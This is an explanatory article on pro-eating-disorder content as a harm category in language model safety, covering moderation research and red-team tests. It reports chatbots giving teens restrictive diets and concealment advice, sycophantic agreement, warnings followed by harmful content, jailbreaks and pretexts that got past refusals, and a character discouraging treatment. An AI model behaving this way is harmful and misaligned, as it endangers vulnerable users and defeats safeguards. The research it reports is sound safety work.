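# Pro-eating-disorder content as a harm category in language model safety

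## What are eating disorders, and what counts as promoting them?

Pro-eating-disorder content is material that encourages, teaches or glorifies disordered eating, or helps someone hide it. It spread on web forums and social media for years before chatbots could write it. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now produce it on request, as advice or as a story. Safety policies increasingly treat it as a harm category, meaning a named class of content that a policy, test or automatic filter handles separately from related ones such as self-harm. It is not always obvious what belongs in the category, partly because of the nature of the illnesses and partly because of how people who have them talk to one another.

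### The disorders and their edges

An eating disorder is a diagnosable mental illness. According to *Adolescents With Eating Disorders in Pediatric Practice*, a set of European recommendations for paediatricians, the two main diagnostic manuals, DSM-5 and ICD-11, define eating disorders as persistent abnormal eating behaviour that significantly impairs physical health or psychosocial functioning. People with anorexia nervosa intensely fear weight gain and restrict food until their body weight is low. People with bulimia nervosa repeatedly binge, eating a large amount quickly and feeling unable to stop, and then try to compensate, for example by purging. People with binge eating disorder binge but do not try to compensate. People with avoidant restrictive food intake disorder avoid food for reasons unrelated to weight or shape, so material that praises thinness has little bearing on that disorder.

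According to the American Psychiatric Association's *What are Eating Disorders?*, up to 5% of the population has an eating disorder, and most cases begin in adolescence or young adulthood. Eating disorders are among the deadliest psychiatric illnesses, because of suicide and medical complications, especially of the heart. They are more common in girls and women but occur at every body size and in every group, so appearance is a poor guide to who has one. People with "atypical" anorexia have the preoccupations of anorexia and may have lost a lot of weight fast. They are not underweight but can still be in serious medical danger, and any system that guesses who is vulnerable from what people report about their bodies will miss them. *Eating Disorders*, a leaflet from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), states that these illnesses are not a choice and that people can recover from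 them completely. Pro-eating-disorder material tends to deny both points.

Disordered eating is a wider term than eating disorder and covers harmful eating behaviour that may fall short of a diagnosis. *Disordered Eating and Eating Disorders in Pediatric Obesity* describes the difference as one of frequency and severity. Both can involve a hostile attitude to one's own shape, unhealthy attempts to control weight, and bingeing. Binge eating disorder, for example, requires roughly weekly episodes over three months, so somebody who binges less often does not meet the criteria for diagnosis.

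People often misjudge whether their disordered eating amounts to a disorder. Liu, Hay and Conti (2022), in *Perspectives on barriers to treatment engagement of people with eating disorder symptoms*, studied 56 people who reported symptoms and had never had treatment. Forty of them had no professional diagnosis, but the group's typical symptom score was well above the level that suggests a probable disorder. Five said they were not ill enough, or not thin enough, to need help. This is a good reason to define the harmful material in terms of disordered eating rather than diagnosis, because the writer and reader of a text may not know whether a diagnosis would apply.

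### Why someone may want help staying ill

Unlike most illnesses, anorexia is often at least partly welcome to the people who have it. Clinicians call it egosyntonic, meaning that the person values the disorder and may feel it to be part of who they are. *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia* (2017), a review by Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell, describes a study in which 18 patients each wrote two letters to their anorexia, one as a friend and one as an enemy. In the friend letters, patients thanked it for structure and safety, a sense of skill, confidence, and a way to avoid painful feelings. In the enemy letters, they complained of false promises, lost friends and the exhaustion of thinking about food all day. Some patients credited the illness with helping them cope with emotion and also blamed it for stifling their emotional life.

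That attachment gets in the way of recovery. Another team interviewed 36 Norwegian women during or soon after treatment, and 27 said the benefits of anorexia interfered with their wish to get better. In a study of 233 women, those who believed most strongly in the benefits were also the most severely ill, while beliefs about the drawbacks showed no such link. This is a correlation, so severe illness might produce the belief as easily as the belief sustains the illness. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, 11 of the 56 untreated people gave some form of this attachment as their reason for not seeking help, and one 17-year-old feared that treatment would take the disorder away from her.

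Not everyone with an eating disorder identifies with it. In *How and why does the disease progress?*, an interview study of women with long-standing anorexia, ten participants talked about identity; five identified with the illness and five rejected any such connection. The evidence is also mostly about anorexia. The American Psychiatric Association describes binges as typically secretive and shameful, which is very different from a valued identity, although *Rethinking crossover and recovery in eating disorders* cites research in which some patients valued bingeing as a release.

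Still, it happens often enough to change what a request for help can mean. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) note in *Safer for Whom?* that vulnerable people may experience disordered behaviour as progress towards a body goal and not as a symptom. Their questions to an AI assistant then look like anyone else's questions about diet or exercise, and an assistant that simply helps with the stated goal reinforces the disorder. Their ambivalence gives some hope, however. In a study that recruited 14 people through pro-anorexia websites, one participant said in a single sentence that they did and did not want to recover. A reply that keeps recovery open as an option may encourage the part of the person that wants it.

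### Pro-anorexia communities

Pro-anorexia sites and online communities present anorexia as a way of life rather than an illness. According to the literature review in *Safe Spaces or Toxic Places?* (Lerman, Chu and colleagues, 2024), members share tips on losing weight and concealing the loss, as well as thinspiration, meaning images or text that promote extreme thinness. Members may compete with one another, ask the group to hold them to their targets, or look for a partner to restrict food with.

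People with eating disorders often feel stigmatised and misunderstood, and they also come to forums for belonging, empathy and somewhere to complain. Lerman and colleagues used software to estimate the emotions in posts from Twitter (now X) and Reddit. They found that posts in eating disorder communities carried more sadness, fear and anger than posts elsewhere, while the replies carried more joy and love. This pattern is roughly what we would expect if members were comforting each other, which Lerman and colleagues argue also keeps people engaged with a group that harms them.

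Members of these communities may deny that they promote eating disorders. For *Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation*, Feuston, Taylor and Piper (2020) spent two years observing these spaces and interviewed 20 adults with eating disorders who had lost posts, accounts or communities to moderators. Some used "pro-ED" to mean in favour of the people, not the disorder. One interviewee, whom the researchers call Marie, said that she wanted a place to vent while she was not ready for help, and was not mainly there for tips. But the same spaces also held thinspiration, accounts of trying to recover, and harm reduction advice, which aims to make a dangerous behaviour less dangerous for someone who will not stop. Some communities allow this advice freely, while moderators on one Reddit forum oversaw it closely.

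A text's effect on readers is a better test of whether it promotes an eating disorder than where it appears. A bleak first-person account of being ill may not encourage anyone, whereas usable instructions do harm even when the writer means well. The test is hard to apply at scale. Lerman and colleagues wanted to know how much harmful material the communities produced, but decided they could not measure it directly because so much depends on context and because members use coded language or present the material as wellness advice. They instead measured toxicity, meaning rude or hostile language. This measure can miss promotion that is friendly, and the software often flagged people who were attacking pro-anorexia content because they swore a lot.

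### What platforms learned from moderating them

In 2012, after press reports about thinspiration blogs, Tumblr, Pinterest and Instagram each announced plans to limit pro-eating-disorder content. Instagram made certain hashtags unsearchable. Stevie Chancellor and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology later found that users had respelled the restricted terms, and that the respellings grew more complex over time. Users who adopted them participated more and endorsed the material more. Winecoff and Klyman recount these findings in *From Symptoms to Systems* (2025), a study of the risks generative AI poses to people vulnerable to eating disorders. Posts under the altered terms also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts in the wider eating disorder community, according to Georgia Tech's *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016). Stewart,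 Chancellor and colleagues (2017) also found that unusual spellings became more frequent over time in more than two million Instagram posts from the pro-eating-disorder community.

The university's headline, that banning words makes things worse, seems a bit strong. The most committed members are presumably the ones who learn a new spelling, so the altered terms would have gathered the most extreme posts even if the restriction hadn't changed anyone's views. The research does show that a list of forbidden words goes out of date quickly. Odd spelling is also not a reliable sign of bad intent. On TikTok, Lerman and colleagues found misspelled tags, possibly meant to evade moderation, that led to videos about recovery. Chancellor suggested leaving the terms searchable but putting links to sources of help on the results page, and having the search box offer recovery-related terms.

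Removing too much content can also harm people, and the interviews by Feuston and colleagues are the fullest account of how. A woman they call Andrea had treated her posts as a diary. Early in recovery, she reread them to see that her obsessive thoughts were becoming rarer, which she couldn't have done if the posts had been removed. Another, Grace, was trying to regain weight when Instagram removed a photograph of her because she looked too thin; she felt "unworthy to be seen". Photographs taken in recovery can look like thinspiration. Others lost the only people they could talk to, and one former member of a banned Reddit forum wrote that they had been trying to recover and now felt the urge to purge.

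Even the standard offer of a helpline could make someone feel dismissed. Marie was offered one when a calorie-tracking service closed the account she had kept for nearly a decade, and she took it as a request to go away.

The researchers chose these 20 people because moderators had removed some of their content, and only some were in recovery. Interviews with them cannot show how many users the same removals protected. One interviewee stopped posting thinspiration because she feared a ban, though she kept collecting it privately. The study shows how over-removal hurts some of the people moderation is supposed to protect, but not how that harm compares with the benefits.

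Lerman and colleagues compared three platforms that moderated pro-eating-disorder content differently. TikTok blocked searches for pro-anorexia terms and sent users to mental health resources, Reddit had banned pro-eating-disorder forums in 2018 and otherwise relied on community moderators, and Twitter left most of the material up. Their Twitter data covered 2.6 million posts by 557,000 users between October 2022 and March 2023. When they grouped users by who retweeted whom, four of the ten largest clusters promoted anorexia, and users in those four mostly retweeted one another. Users in a fifth cluster largely criticised them. On Reddit, forums about eating disorders had links to forums on many other subjects, and on TikTok the tags leaned towards recovery. People vented and received comfort on Reddit much as they did on Twitter, which suggests that moderation need not destroy this support.

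Lerman and colleagues conclude that moderation disrupts the formation of closed, harmful groups. This is plausible, but the study design alone cannot establish it. The three platforms differ in many ways besides moderation, and the Reddit data begin in 2019, after the ban, so the study cannot compare Reddit before and after it. Feuston and colleagues observed members of the banned Reddit forums moving to other sites, and a platform that pushes people out will look healthier whether or not they are better off. Lerman and colleagues also state that they have no evidence that joining such conversations causes or worsens an eating disorder.

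### How developers keep a chatbot from writing harmful text

A chatbot's developer can intervene at several points before the chatbot produces any text, whereas a platform's moderators deal with posts that other people have already written.

The crudest safeguard is to limit a chatbot to replies that experts have approved. The US National Eating Disorders Association ran a support chatbot called Tessa this way. Winecoff and Klyman report that its technology provider then replaced the fixed replies with a generative model without the association's knowledge. Tessa began giving weight-loss advice, and the association shut it down in 2023. A generative model composes a new reply each time, so nobody can vet its answers in advance, and developers have to shape its behaviour less directly.

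A language model learns to continue text by processing an enormous amount of it, much of it from the web. Developers try to filter out harmful pages, but the filters are imperfect. They then train the model further on examples of good replies and on judgements of which of two replies is better. This further training teaches the model to decline some requests, but similar training can also strongly push a model toward harmful behaviour, as Chu, He and colleagues (2024) deliberately did in *Improving and Assessing the Fidelity of Large Language Models Alignment*. They trained copies of Llama-3, an openly available model from Meta, on up to 10,000 tweets each from different dieting and body-image communities, which took about three hours per copy. The copy trained on pro-eating-disorder tweets wrote in that community's voice, and its answers to a clinical screening questionnaire indicated high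 risk. The copy trained on tweets by critics of diet culture scored lowest.

The second layer is system instructions, which the company running the chatbot writes in ordinary language and places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user. The company might use them to tell the model that its users are teenagers, or that it must not give diet plans. They are easy to write and quick to change, but they work only as far as the model follows them, and a long or cleverly framed conversation can make it less likely to do so.

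The third layer is a classifier, a program separate from the main model and often a smaller language model itself. It reads the user's message, the draft reply or both, and estimates how likely the text is to belong to each category on a list. If the score for a category passes a set threshold, the system can block the reply, replace it with a safer one or send the exchange to a human reviewer. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but also flags people writing about their own recovery. The classifier scores only the categories on its list.

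## What harmful material do chatbots produce?

Winecoff and Klyman interviewed 15 specialists in eating disorders, for 30 to 60 minutes each, to work out what belongs on a list of harmful material. Most were clinicians or academic researchers. The others included a dietitian, an activist, and a current and a former employee of Graphika, a company that studies online communities. Existing safety tests mostly looked for text that openly promotes disordered eating or self-harm, but clinicians also worry about subtler influences that build up over time. Winecoff and Klyman sorted the experts' concerns into seven overlapping categories.

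### Seven kinds of risk

The broadest category is generalised advice on diet and health, such as what a healthy weight is or how to lose a little weight. The question doesn't mention an eating disorder, and the answer may be what a public health agency would give. But the psychologist Christine Peat said a chatbot has no way of knowing who is asking. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who researches eating disorders, said an answer could follow the guidelines and still be "just wrong for this population". Another clinician, Brittany Matheson, said a doughnut for breakfast is a poor choice for someone with diabetes but may be the healthiest one for someone with anorexia. People with eating disorders often think in black and white, so they may treat a rough guideline as a rule. In children and teenagers, even casual dieting can escalate quickly. Adding a caveat may not help much, because people with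 eating disorders may not read it the way the developer intended.

Encouragement of disordered behaviour is more obviously dangerous. The chatbot approves of the behaviour or supplies practical strategies for it. Nandini Datta, a clinical psychologist, feared that young people who use chatbots this way may become ill faster than those who don't. Such encouragement can be hard to distinguish from general health advice, since the same fact about food can serve either purpose. Clinicians use a patient's tone, history and body language to tell which purpose it would serve. If a patient asks why she has to eat so much, a clinician may respond to the anxiety behind the question, while a chatbot tends to just answer it. The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm, so developers have no agreed clinical position to adopt.

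Advice on hiding an eating disorder is harmful because it can delay treatment, which often begins when a parent or friend notices something wrong. A chatbot feels more private than a pro-anorexia forum, which may remove some of the shame that would otherwise stop a teenager from asking for such advice. The intent behind some questions can't be determined from the wording alone. For example, a request for the warning signs of an eating disorder might come from a worried parent or from a child who is hiding one.

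Winecoff and Klyman use "thinspiration" broadly to cover idealised bodies and socially respectable dieting as well as extreme thinness. Older magazine images were often so remote from a reader's life that she could dismiss them, but an image generator can produce a thinner body with the user's own hair, age and ethnicity. Patients often lower their target weight as they lose weight, and the generator can supply a new picture each time. Pictures of larger bodies can have a similar effect on someone who sees such bodies as something to fear. Text can also be thinspiration, such as an admiring account of what a glamorous person eats in a day.

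A chatbot can also reinforce negative beliefs about oneself without mentioning food. For example, when a young person vents about being a failure, the chatbot may match their mood, and the two keep dwelling on the negative feelings, which psychologists call co-rumination. Praise can also be a problem, because many people with eating disorders are perfectionists whose self-esteem depends on meeting strict standards. A chatbot that applauds productivity and ambitious goals may make those standards feel compulsory. This is probably the hardest category for a filter to catch, because it has no particular vocabulary and each message may be harmless when read alone.

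Excessive focus on the body is the least obvious safety problem. People with eating disorders are unusually sensitive to bodily sensations and tend to fixate on the parts of themselves they dislike. While helping to develop a digital tool for patients, Matheson had to warn her colleagues that a standard relaxation exercise, which would be fine for most users, could trigger this fixation if it drew attention to certain body parts.

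The last category is stereotypes about who gets eating disorders. A chatbot or image generator that always portrays patients as thin, white, young and female makes it harder for everyone else to recognise their symptoms. Sharon Maxwell, the activist among the interviewees, said this kind of stereotype had left her undiagnosed for 19 years and nearly killed her. Such stereotypes are particularly dangerous for people with atypical anorexia, because a chatbot that mistakes them for ordinary dieters may encourage them to lose more weight.

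These categories are expert judgements. Winecoff and Klyman recruited experts first from their own professional networks and then through referrals. They chose experts over patients partly because discussing such material might distress patients. They collected examples from public chatbots but did not test them systematically. In December 2024, Google's Gemini gave advice on hiding restriction. In July 2025, xAI's Grok gave guidance on extreme weight loss even after the user had disclosed an unhealthy aim. Winecoff and Klyman left out the most extreme outputs they had seen, on the experts' recommendation. These few selected exchanges show that such failures are possible, but not how often they happen.

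### Deliberate misuse and ordinary use

Some users seek help staying ill. Others ask an ordinary question, and the answer happens to worsen a vulnerability they already had, which Winecoff and Klyman call incidental harm. People who ask for help hiding their illness usually know they are seeking harmful help, whereas hardly anyone seeks out a stereotype or an ill-judged relaxation exercise. Harmful health advice and thinspiration may be either sought or incidental. The same person may also start with a sincere question about nutrition that stirs up thoughts leading to a more extreme question hours or days later.

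A safeguard can block requests for help with purging, but it can't sensibly block every question about breakfast. Of the seven categories, only encouragement, concealment and thinspiration clearly amount to pro-eating-disorder content. The other four can hurt a vulnerable person without promoting eating disorders, and a model that refused every request for pro-eating-disorder content would still produce them.

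"Misuse" also fits some of the deliberate cases poorly, because people who see restriction as progress may feel they are using a chatbot as its makers intended.

### Why a chatbot might be worse than a web page

Most of this material was available online before chatbots existed, so the case for extra concern rests on how chatbots produce and deliver it.

Part of that case concerns training data, which mixes sound health information with pro-eating-disorder material and a great deal of marketing from the diet industry. Keyword filters tend to miss posts by influencers who don't recognise their own eating as disordered and describe it as healthy living. Aaron Flores, the dietitian in the group, expected models to reproduce a culture hostile to fat people and preoccupied with dieting. If he is right, the bias will appear mostly in everyday advice, where nobody is checking for it.

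Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. This tendency, called sycophancy, comes partly from training that rewards replies people like. OpenAI once withdrew a ChatGPT update that made the chatbot so agreeable that it encouraged harmful behaviour. Agreement is particularly hazardous here because people in distress often look for confirmation of their worst beliefs about themselves. Some researchers have proposed chatbots that gently challenge the user, as a cognitive behavioural therapist would.

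Personalisation makes a reply feel more relevant and perhaps more persuasive as a result. Many chatbots now also remember earlier conversations, so past requests can shape later answers. Winecoff and Klyman compare this with social media feeds and targeted advertising. People with a history of disordered eating have described weight-loss adverts that seemed to follow them, and for some the adverts revived a fixation they had begun to overcome. The comparison is reasonable, but it is an analogy, since a chatbot does not choose its replies in the way an advertising system chooses adverts. Memory might also help by letting a chatbot detect that someone is getting worse over several weeks, although keeping the necessary records creates a privacy problem.

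People tend to regard chatbots as more authoritative than other digital sources and to question them less. The most direct evidence of this among people with eating disorders is a study, described below, in which 26 women used a chatbot for ten days.

### Two tests by a campaign group

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, ran an early test in June 2023. Its researchers wrote 20 text prompts based on research and on posts in eating disorder forums. They gave each prompt to three chatbots and judged 14 of the 60 replies (23%) harmful. When they repeated the prompts with "jailbreaks", wording designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, they judged 40 of the 60 replies (67%) harmful.

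| Chatbot (2023 version) | Harmful replies out of 20 | Harmful replies out of 20, safeguards circumvented |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4 | 20 |
| Google Bard | 10 | 8 |
| Snapchat My AI | 0 | 12 |

My AI gave no harmful replies to plain requests but did give some when testers tried to get around its safeguards, so its clean score on plain requests was little evidence of robustness. Bard did slightly better when testers tried to get around its safeguards, but this is probably noise. Each chatbot answered each version of a prompt only once, so differences of two or three replies mean very little.

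The researchers gave a separate set of 20 prompts to three image generators, and 32% of the results glorified unrealistic or dangerously thin bodies. OpenAI's Dall-E produced such results for 2 prompts, Midjourney for 6 and Stability AI's DreamStudio for 11.

Of the harmful text replies, 94% warned that the content might be dangerous or told the user to see a professional. These were partial refusals, meaning replies that warn or hedge but supply the harmful content anyway, so a reader looking for instructions still gets them. The models had apparently detected that the request was risky, but this changed the tone of the answer more than its substance.

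None of those systems is current. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the Center for Countering Digital Hate tested ChatGPT again, this time running GPT-4o, which is also now an old model. Researchers opened accounts for three invented 13-year-olds, including a girl unhappy with her appearance and fixated on losing weight. ChatGPT gave her a dangerously restrictive diet plan within 20 minutes and advice on hiding her eating habits from her family within 25. Associated Press journalists reviewed more than three hours of the conversations and saw the same pattern as in 2023, in which a warning came before a detailed, personalised plan (*Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*, PBS, 2025).

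The researchers also sent each of their 60 prompts to the model 20 times through its programming interface. One researcher labelled the replies, a second checked the labels, and a third helped settle disagreements. On eating disorders, 264 of 400 replies (66%) were harmful, compared with 50% on drugs and alcohol and 44% on suicide and self-harm. OpenAI may have guarded this subject less well than the others, but the ranking could also partly reflect the choice of prompts, because the three sets weren't matched for severity. The eating disorder set ranged from openly dangerous requests to a fairly innocent one about food and stress.

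Across all three subjects, 36 of the 60 prompts produced at least one harmful reply. Those 36 account for all 638 harmful replies, so on average they drew a harmful reply almost nine times in ten. ChatGPT was therefore fairly consistent when given the same prompt repeatedly, and the overall rate of harmful replies depends mostly on which prompts the researchers wrote. Only 20 prompts were about eating disorders, so the 66% rate of harmful replies to them is a poor guide to how ChatGPT would answer a different set of questions, let alone the questions teenagers really ask.

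The same 60 prompts led to harmful answers more often in the live conversations, where 45 of them did so. The Center for Countering Digital Hate suggests that hidden instructions in the ChatGPT app might make it more compliant. Another likely reason is that when ChatGPT refused in the live chats, researchers tried again with a stated pretext, which often worked. They also accepted ChatGPT's offers to continue when these seemed likely to produce something harmful. In the automated test, 47% of the harmful replies suggested a next step, and some of those suggestions led further into the harmful topic.

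*Fake Friend* compares its 66% with a figure of 41% from 2023 and concludes that ChatGPT has not improved, but the two figures aren't comparable. The 41% pooled six tools and included images and replies obtained by circumventing safeguards. ChatGPT's own score on plain requests in 2023 was 4 out of 20, and that isn't directly comparable either, because the researchers used different prompts and sent each only once. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's summary, *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025), argues that the failures are not a random bug and result from deliberately human-like design. The repeated trials support the claim that the failures aren't random, but they can't establish that the design causes them, because nobody tested a less human-like design for comparison.

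### Tessa, a helpline chatbot

Tessa, the US National Eating Disorders Association's support chatbot, gave harmful advice without users having to trick it. According to Psychiatric Times (2025), professors developed it with funding from the National Institute of Mental Health, and the association planned for it to replace a telephone helpline that took 70,000 calls a year. Tessa gave users diets, vigorous exercise programmes and suggestions to check their weight often. This is a clear example of the category of generalised health advice. Much of it would have been unremarkable on a fitness website, but these users had contacted an eating disorder charity for help.

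Psychiatric Times reports that the association withdrew Tessa almost immediately, but Winecoff and Klyman report that it had run for over a year and received good feedback at first. Both can be true if the association withdrew Tessa soon after the harmful advice, not soon after the original launch. The longer history also fits Tessa's later switch from approved replies to a generative model.

A chatbot limited to approved replies can still praise thinness. Fitzsimmons-Craft told Winecoff and Klyman about a rule-based chatbot she had worked on, which asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves and then praised whatever they wrote. Some users named a visible sign of how thin they were. Clinicians reading the conversations noticed the problem, and because the script was fixed, the team could find the faulty line and redesign the exchange.

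### Characters built to encourage anorexia

On Character.AI, a platform popular with teenagers, users create chatbot characters for others to talk to. In late 2024, Futurism reporters found characters that presented themselves as anorexia coaches through simple keyword searches. The reporters set their age to 16 and described a body at the low end of the healthy weight range. One coach approved a target weight that would have made them dangerously underweight, and another told them that their healthy weight was too high. Both recommended regimes that no clinician would recommend. Users had already started more than 13,900 chats with one of the characters.

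Other characters offered romance and comfort to a user with an eating disorder. One, written as a supportive boyfriend, turned controlling when the reporters mentioned calling a helpline. It insisted that only it could help and that doctors knew nothing about eating disorders. Such replies may be as harmful as the coaching because they discourage the user from getting treatment, but a filter that looks for diet plans would miss them.

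Character.AI's terms already prohibited content that glorified eating disorders. After Futurism sent its findings to Character.AI, the company removed some of the characters and left others up. It said it moderated characters proactively and in response to reports, and was introducing stricter features for users under 18.

Graphika's *Character Flaws*, which covers characters active on five platforms at the end of January 2025, describes existing eating disorder and self-harm communities as early adopters of the tools for building these characters. Members swapped instructions on Tumblr and X, and mostly discussed Character.AI. Some characters acted as a friend with the same illness, who used the community's slang and was pleased whenever the user restricted. Others insulted the user. Graphika's analysts think the characters probably meet a social need, because members of these communities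 often say they joined to feel less alone. Older forums met the same need, but people on a forum sometimes recover, leave or tell a friend that they are worried, which these characters are not built to do.

### Ten days with a supportive chatbot

In the tests and investigations so far, researchers and journalists posed as users. *Private Yet Social* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2024) studied people who had eating disorders. The researchers recruited 26 women aged 18 to 38 through online support communities and gave them a chatbot called WellnessBot for ten days. Sixteen had bulimia, six had binge eating disorder and four had anorexia; half had a formal diagnosis. WellnessBot ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, with instructions to act as a supportive mentor. It had a record of past chats and a plan from each participant listing her goals, her warning signs and what helped her cope. Two of the researchers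 read the conversations every day so they could step in if a reply threatened someone's life, which never happened.

Twenty of the 25 participants who answered the question rated WellnessBot helpful or very helpful for their recovery, and 22 wanted to keep using a chatbot like it. They valued being able to talk without being judged or having to manage someone else's feelings. One woman with anorexia took WellnessBot's suggestion to talk to her husband, who then looked into hospital treatment with her. Another said the conversations had made her see that bingeing and purging were damaging her relationships.

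The chat logs also contained replies that a clinician would object to. WellnessBot congratulated a user on losing weight, recommended foods because they were low in calories, and singled out one item in a user's breakfast as bad. It praised a woman with anorexia for not eating more when she had wanted to. It also wrongly described a common after-effect of severe restriction as a treatment strategy. Nobody had asked for pro-eating-disorder content. The developers had built the chatbot for recovery and removed unsuitable goals from the participants' plans beforehand, but it still congratulated users for eating less, as people often do.

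None of the 26 participants reported harm from WellnessBot in the interviews afterwards. The researchers had warned them at the start that the chatbot could give harmful advice and had asked them to judge its replies critically. Many trusted it anyway because they knew AI learns from a lot of data and assumed the data was good. One supposed that the data must include the experience of people who had recovered. One participant pictured WellnessBot as a teacher who was herself thin and in control of her eating. If users don't notice harmful replies, user satisfaction and complaints are poor measures of safety, and a company that relied on them would have judged this chatbot a success.

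Choi and colleagues also gave participants a questionnaire about the illness before and after the ten days. Afterward, participants felt that treatment could help them more, which is encouraging. They were also less concerned about their condition, which is harder to interpret. People tend to underestimate these illnesses, so less concern could mean either less distress or less motivation to get better. The study had no comparison group, and the questionnaire measured attitudes, not symptoms.

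### How common it is, and whether it makes people ill

None of this work shows how many people use chatbots to support an eating disorder. In 2023 the Center for Countering Digital Hate found members of a forum with more than 500,000 users sharing meal plans and thinspiration they had made with AI, but that figure counts all the forum's users, not just those who shared such material. The 13,900 chats with one Character.AI coach could have come from a few hundred people who used it often or thousands who tried it briefly. Winecoff and Klyman state that they have no evidence on how common or severe the risks in their taxonomy are.

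Tests of harmful replies don't show whether a chatbot made anyone more ill, because they record only what the model wrote, and the readers were researchers. Kendrin Sonneville, a nutrition scientist at the University of Michigan who reviewed the Character.AI conversations for Futurism, said the effects of pro-anorexia messages from chatbots had not been well studied. She expected them to be bad, because exposure to such messages in older formats raises the risk of disordered eating, and a chatbot delivers them in a long conversation fitted to the user. Her guess seems sensible, but establishing cause would be difficult, since people who look for an anorexia coach are likely to be ill already, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign one at random. Two years later, Chatterjee and Rascoe (2026), in *People ask AI chatbots for diet advice*, a report for the US broadcaster NPR, still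 said only that chatbots' advice could be making eating disorders worse.

There is better evidence that some chatbots can help. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Cheng, 2026) summarises a trial by Heinz and colleagues in adults with depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders. Those who used a generative chatbot improved more than those on a waiting list. People on a waiting list get no support, so some of the benefit may have come from having any regular support. The result also can't be applied to a general-purpose chatbot, which has no way of knowing that a person asking about breakfast is at risk.

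## Why is it a harm category of its own?

A separate category for pro-eating-disorder content makes sense only if the material does harm and a broader category, such as self-harm, handles it badly. There is decent evidence of harm, although most of it concerns the minutes or weeks after someone sees the material. Fewer studies have looked at whether a broader category handles it badly, so that claim depends more on reasoning from how eating disorders work.

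### How deadly the illnesses are

*Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa* (Lai, Lai et al., 2025) combined 22 studies that compared deaths among people with anorexia with the number expected in the general population of the same age and sex. Patients died at about five times the expected rate, with a margin of error from roughly three and a half to seven times. Suicide caused 21% of the deaths and heart problems 19%. Most of the studies followed patients at specialist clinics, who tend to be more ill than others with the diagnosis, and the analysis left out studies in which nobody died, both of which probably raise the estimate.

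Eating disorders other than anorexia seem to be less deadly. In *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders*, a study of English medical records, people with any eating disorder diagnosis died at about twice the rate of people without one, and people with anorexia at about three and a half times the rate. There was no clear increase for bulimia, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule one out. The relative increase in mortality was larger in men than in women, which is another reason not to design a safeguard around the stereotype of a young female patient.

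Death rates from anorexia measure how deadly the illness is, and they are not evidence that reading pro-eating-disorder content has any effect. But if the content worsens anorexia in even a few people, the harm could be severe.

### What exposure does to viewers

In the best-known experiment, from 2007, Anna Bardone-Cone and Kamila Cass of the University of Missouri looked at more than 300 pro-anorexia websites and built a typical one. They randomly assigned 235 female undergraduates to spend 25 minutes on that site, on a fashion site with average-sized models, or on a home décor site. According to Eating Disorders Review's *Pondering Pro-Anorexia Websites* (2007), the women who saw the pro-anorexia site were in a worse mood afterwards than the others, had lower social self-esteem, felt less confident about their appearance, and thought of themselves as heavier.

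The women were assigned to the sites at random, so the site itself very probably caused the difference. The fashion site also showed women's bodies, so the harm seems to come from how the pro-anorexia site presented thinness, not just from looking at other women. But Bardone-Cone and Cass took their measurements right after the viewing. They asked the women what they expected to do over the next day or so, and did not record what they actually did.

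*Impact of exposure to pro‐eating disorder websites on eating behaviour* (Jett, LaPorte and Wanchisn, 2010) measured how viewing such sites affected eating. College women with no history of an eating disorder spent an hour and a half on pro-eating-disorder sites, health and exercise sites, or tourist sites. Those who saw the pro-eating-disorder sites ate significantly less in the following week and said they had used techniques they found there. The changes lasted for three weeks after the study ended.

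The reported drop in calorie intake among college women who viewed pro-eating-disorder websites is probably the most worrying result in the literature, but the study was small. Newswise's *pro eating disorder website viewings encourage dangerous calorie drop in college women* reports that 90 women enrolled and 73 finished, across all the groups. The researchers relied on food diaries, which are not very accurate, and a woman who has just read pages of praise for restriction may under-report what she eats as well as eat less.

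*A Meta‐Analysis Examining the Influence of Pro‐Eating Disorder Websites on Body Image* (Rodgers, Lowy and colleagues, 2016) pooled nine studies and expressed each result as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in units of the normal spread between people. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect size (*d*) | Statistically significant? |
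|---|---|---|---|
| Negative mood | 3 | 1.00 | Yes |
| Dieting | 6 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Dissatisfaction with one's body | 5 | 0.41 | Yes |
| Bulimic symptoms | 4 | 0.22 | No |

The largest effect comes from only three studies, and the estimate for bulimic symptoms is too imprecise to show whether exposure is linked to them. Rodgers and colleagues also accepted any study of the relationship between exposure and these outcomes, whether survey or experiment, so the pooled figures may overstate what the websites caused.

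An older systematic review, *The Effects of Viewing Pro-Eating Disorder Websites*, covers seven studies. Three found more dieting and exercise among viewers, and two of those suggested that the websites were the cause. The evidence linking the sites to perfectionism and a drive for thinness was only correlational. But one study found that viewers were less likely to binge or purge.

Correlations are hard to interpret here because people who are already ill go looking for this material. Harper, Sperry and Thompson (2008), in *Viewership of Pro-Eating Disorder Websites*, surveyed 1,575 women. Those who visited pro-eating-disorder sites had more disturbed eating and were less satisfied with their bodies than women who visited neither these sites nor professional sites about eating disorders. But the women who visited pro-eating-disorder sites did not differ on any measure from those who visited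 only professional sites. Medical information pages presumably don't cause eating disorders, so worried women probably seek out both kinds of site. However, the women who visited only professional sites differed from the non-visitors on only one of four measures, so the comparison doesn't show that pro-eating-disorder sites are harmless.

In *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss*, Feldhege, Moessner and Bauer (2021) tracked the current and target weights that 1,170 members of a pro-eating-disorder forum on Reddit displayed beside their usernames. The data covered 15 months, ending when Reddit banned the forum. On average, both weights fell. More active members lost more weight, and even members who were already dangerously thin kept losing weight.

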